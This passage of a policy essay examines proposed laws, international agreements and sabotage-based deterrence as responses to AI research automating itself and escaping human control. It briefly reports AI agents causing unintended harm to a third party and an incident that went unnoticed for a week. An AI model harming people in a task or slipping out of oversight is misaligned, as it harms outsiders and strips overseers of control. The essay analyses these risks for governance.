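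Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers get approval before they release an advanced model. The rule is clear and outsiders can check it, but it comes too late to defend against a closed loop, because a company could use an unreleased model to build several successors.

The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, with one Republican supporter. It comes closest to addressing the conditions for losing control, since it would put government evaluators inside the companies and allow limits on the pace of capability growth. It would also make a developer liable when its model does something unintended to a third party, as OpenAI's agents did. But most of its measures would start only 18 months after enactment, so even if it became law in January 2027, they would begin around July 2028. By Todd's extrapolation, Anthropic's research would be close to fully automated half a year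 before then. That forecast may well be wrong, but a law meant to prevent runaway capability growth should take effect early enough to work even if the forecast is right.

Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they comply. Mowshowitz agrees on both points, but adds that liability alone isn't enough because the incentives are misaligned. A company can't pay compensation after a strict loss of control, so the threat of a lawsuit does the least to deter the worst outcome.

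The political setting is changing. Parekh (2026) notes in *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January. According to Amodei, the White House's Accord on Super Intelligence also recommends measures similar to embedded evaluators. However, an American law would not bind a laboratory in China.

### What governments have agreed so far

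Britain will lead the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China, in 2027. Andy Burnham wants its members to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public good and be kept out of the wrong hands.

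The first three address real weaknesses, especially in monitoring. But they describe results without setting a limit on automation or consequences for countries that ignore them, and the G20 can't compel its members to comply. Much will depend on the standards that the AI Security Institute is due to publish before the G20's next meeting, in Miami. If those standards specify what inspectors may see, outsiders might be able to verify compliance with the compact.

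Others want a more direct limit. In September, several heads of state issued "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". In *We must pressure AI companies*, a reply from the campaign group Future of Life Institute, Brakel (2026) said companies should immediately limit their use of recursive self-improvement. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), published with two other organisations during the UN General Assembly, urged governments to limit it. These appeals address the closed loop by name, but none can make a developer comply.

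The United States and China have made a start. After a summit in September, Washington announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Donald Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while the Chinese account called for AI to always stay under human control. Voice of America adds that the US treasury secretary described an agreement to keep people involved in military decisions made with AI, but that neither government included it in a written statement.

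The incident channel is the most practical of these results, because a government that loses control of an AI system could use it to warn the other not to mistake the consequences for an attack. But the government can't send a warning until the company notices the problem, and OpenAI took at least a week to notice one in July. The other results are too vague to verify. A promise about military decisions also doesn't cover self-improvement in a commercial laboratory, where the conditions for losing control are most advanced.

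### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that if a state refuses every agreement and races for superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, and that the expectation of sabotage can deter a state from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Rivals have reason to act because the project threatens them whether the state loses control of the AI or keeps control and uses it to dominate others.

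The threat would escalate from spying to covert interference, open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and finally wider conflict. Hendrycks and colleagues think a state could not easily protect itself. Burying a data centre would take three to five times as long as building a normal one, could push the project's cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and would still leave it open to damage by insiders.

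Unlike a voluntary pause, deterrence doesn't depend on goodwill. Hendrycks and colleagues consider voluntary moratoria unrealistic because armies want the same dangerous abilities that would trigger a moratorium, and because a treaty nobody can verify leaves each side afraid the other is cheating. They also claim the deterrence standoff already exists and states only need to recognise it.

The main objection is that a rival has to identify a forbidden project correctly and in time. Nuclear deterrence responds to an attack, which is usually hard to miss, but here the trigger would be progress inside a laboratory. Even METR, with Anthropic's cooperation, could estimate the company's progress only roughly, and a foreign intelligence agency would know less. Waiting for proof might let the loop close first, while acting on a rumour could start a war between nuclear powers over an ordinary commercial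 data centre.

To reduce this danger, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree on what each step of escalation means, build large data centres far from cities, and distinguish destabilising projects from everyday AI services. They also suggest that AI systems could one day inspect a site and report only whether it complies, without revealing its secrets. These measures would make mistakes less likely, but they need much of the same information as a verified pause. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand inspections. If it does, those inspections could also support a pause, and states might never have to carry out the threat.
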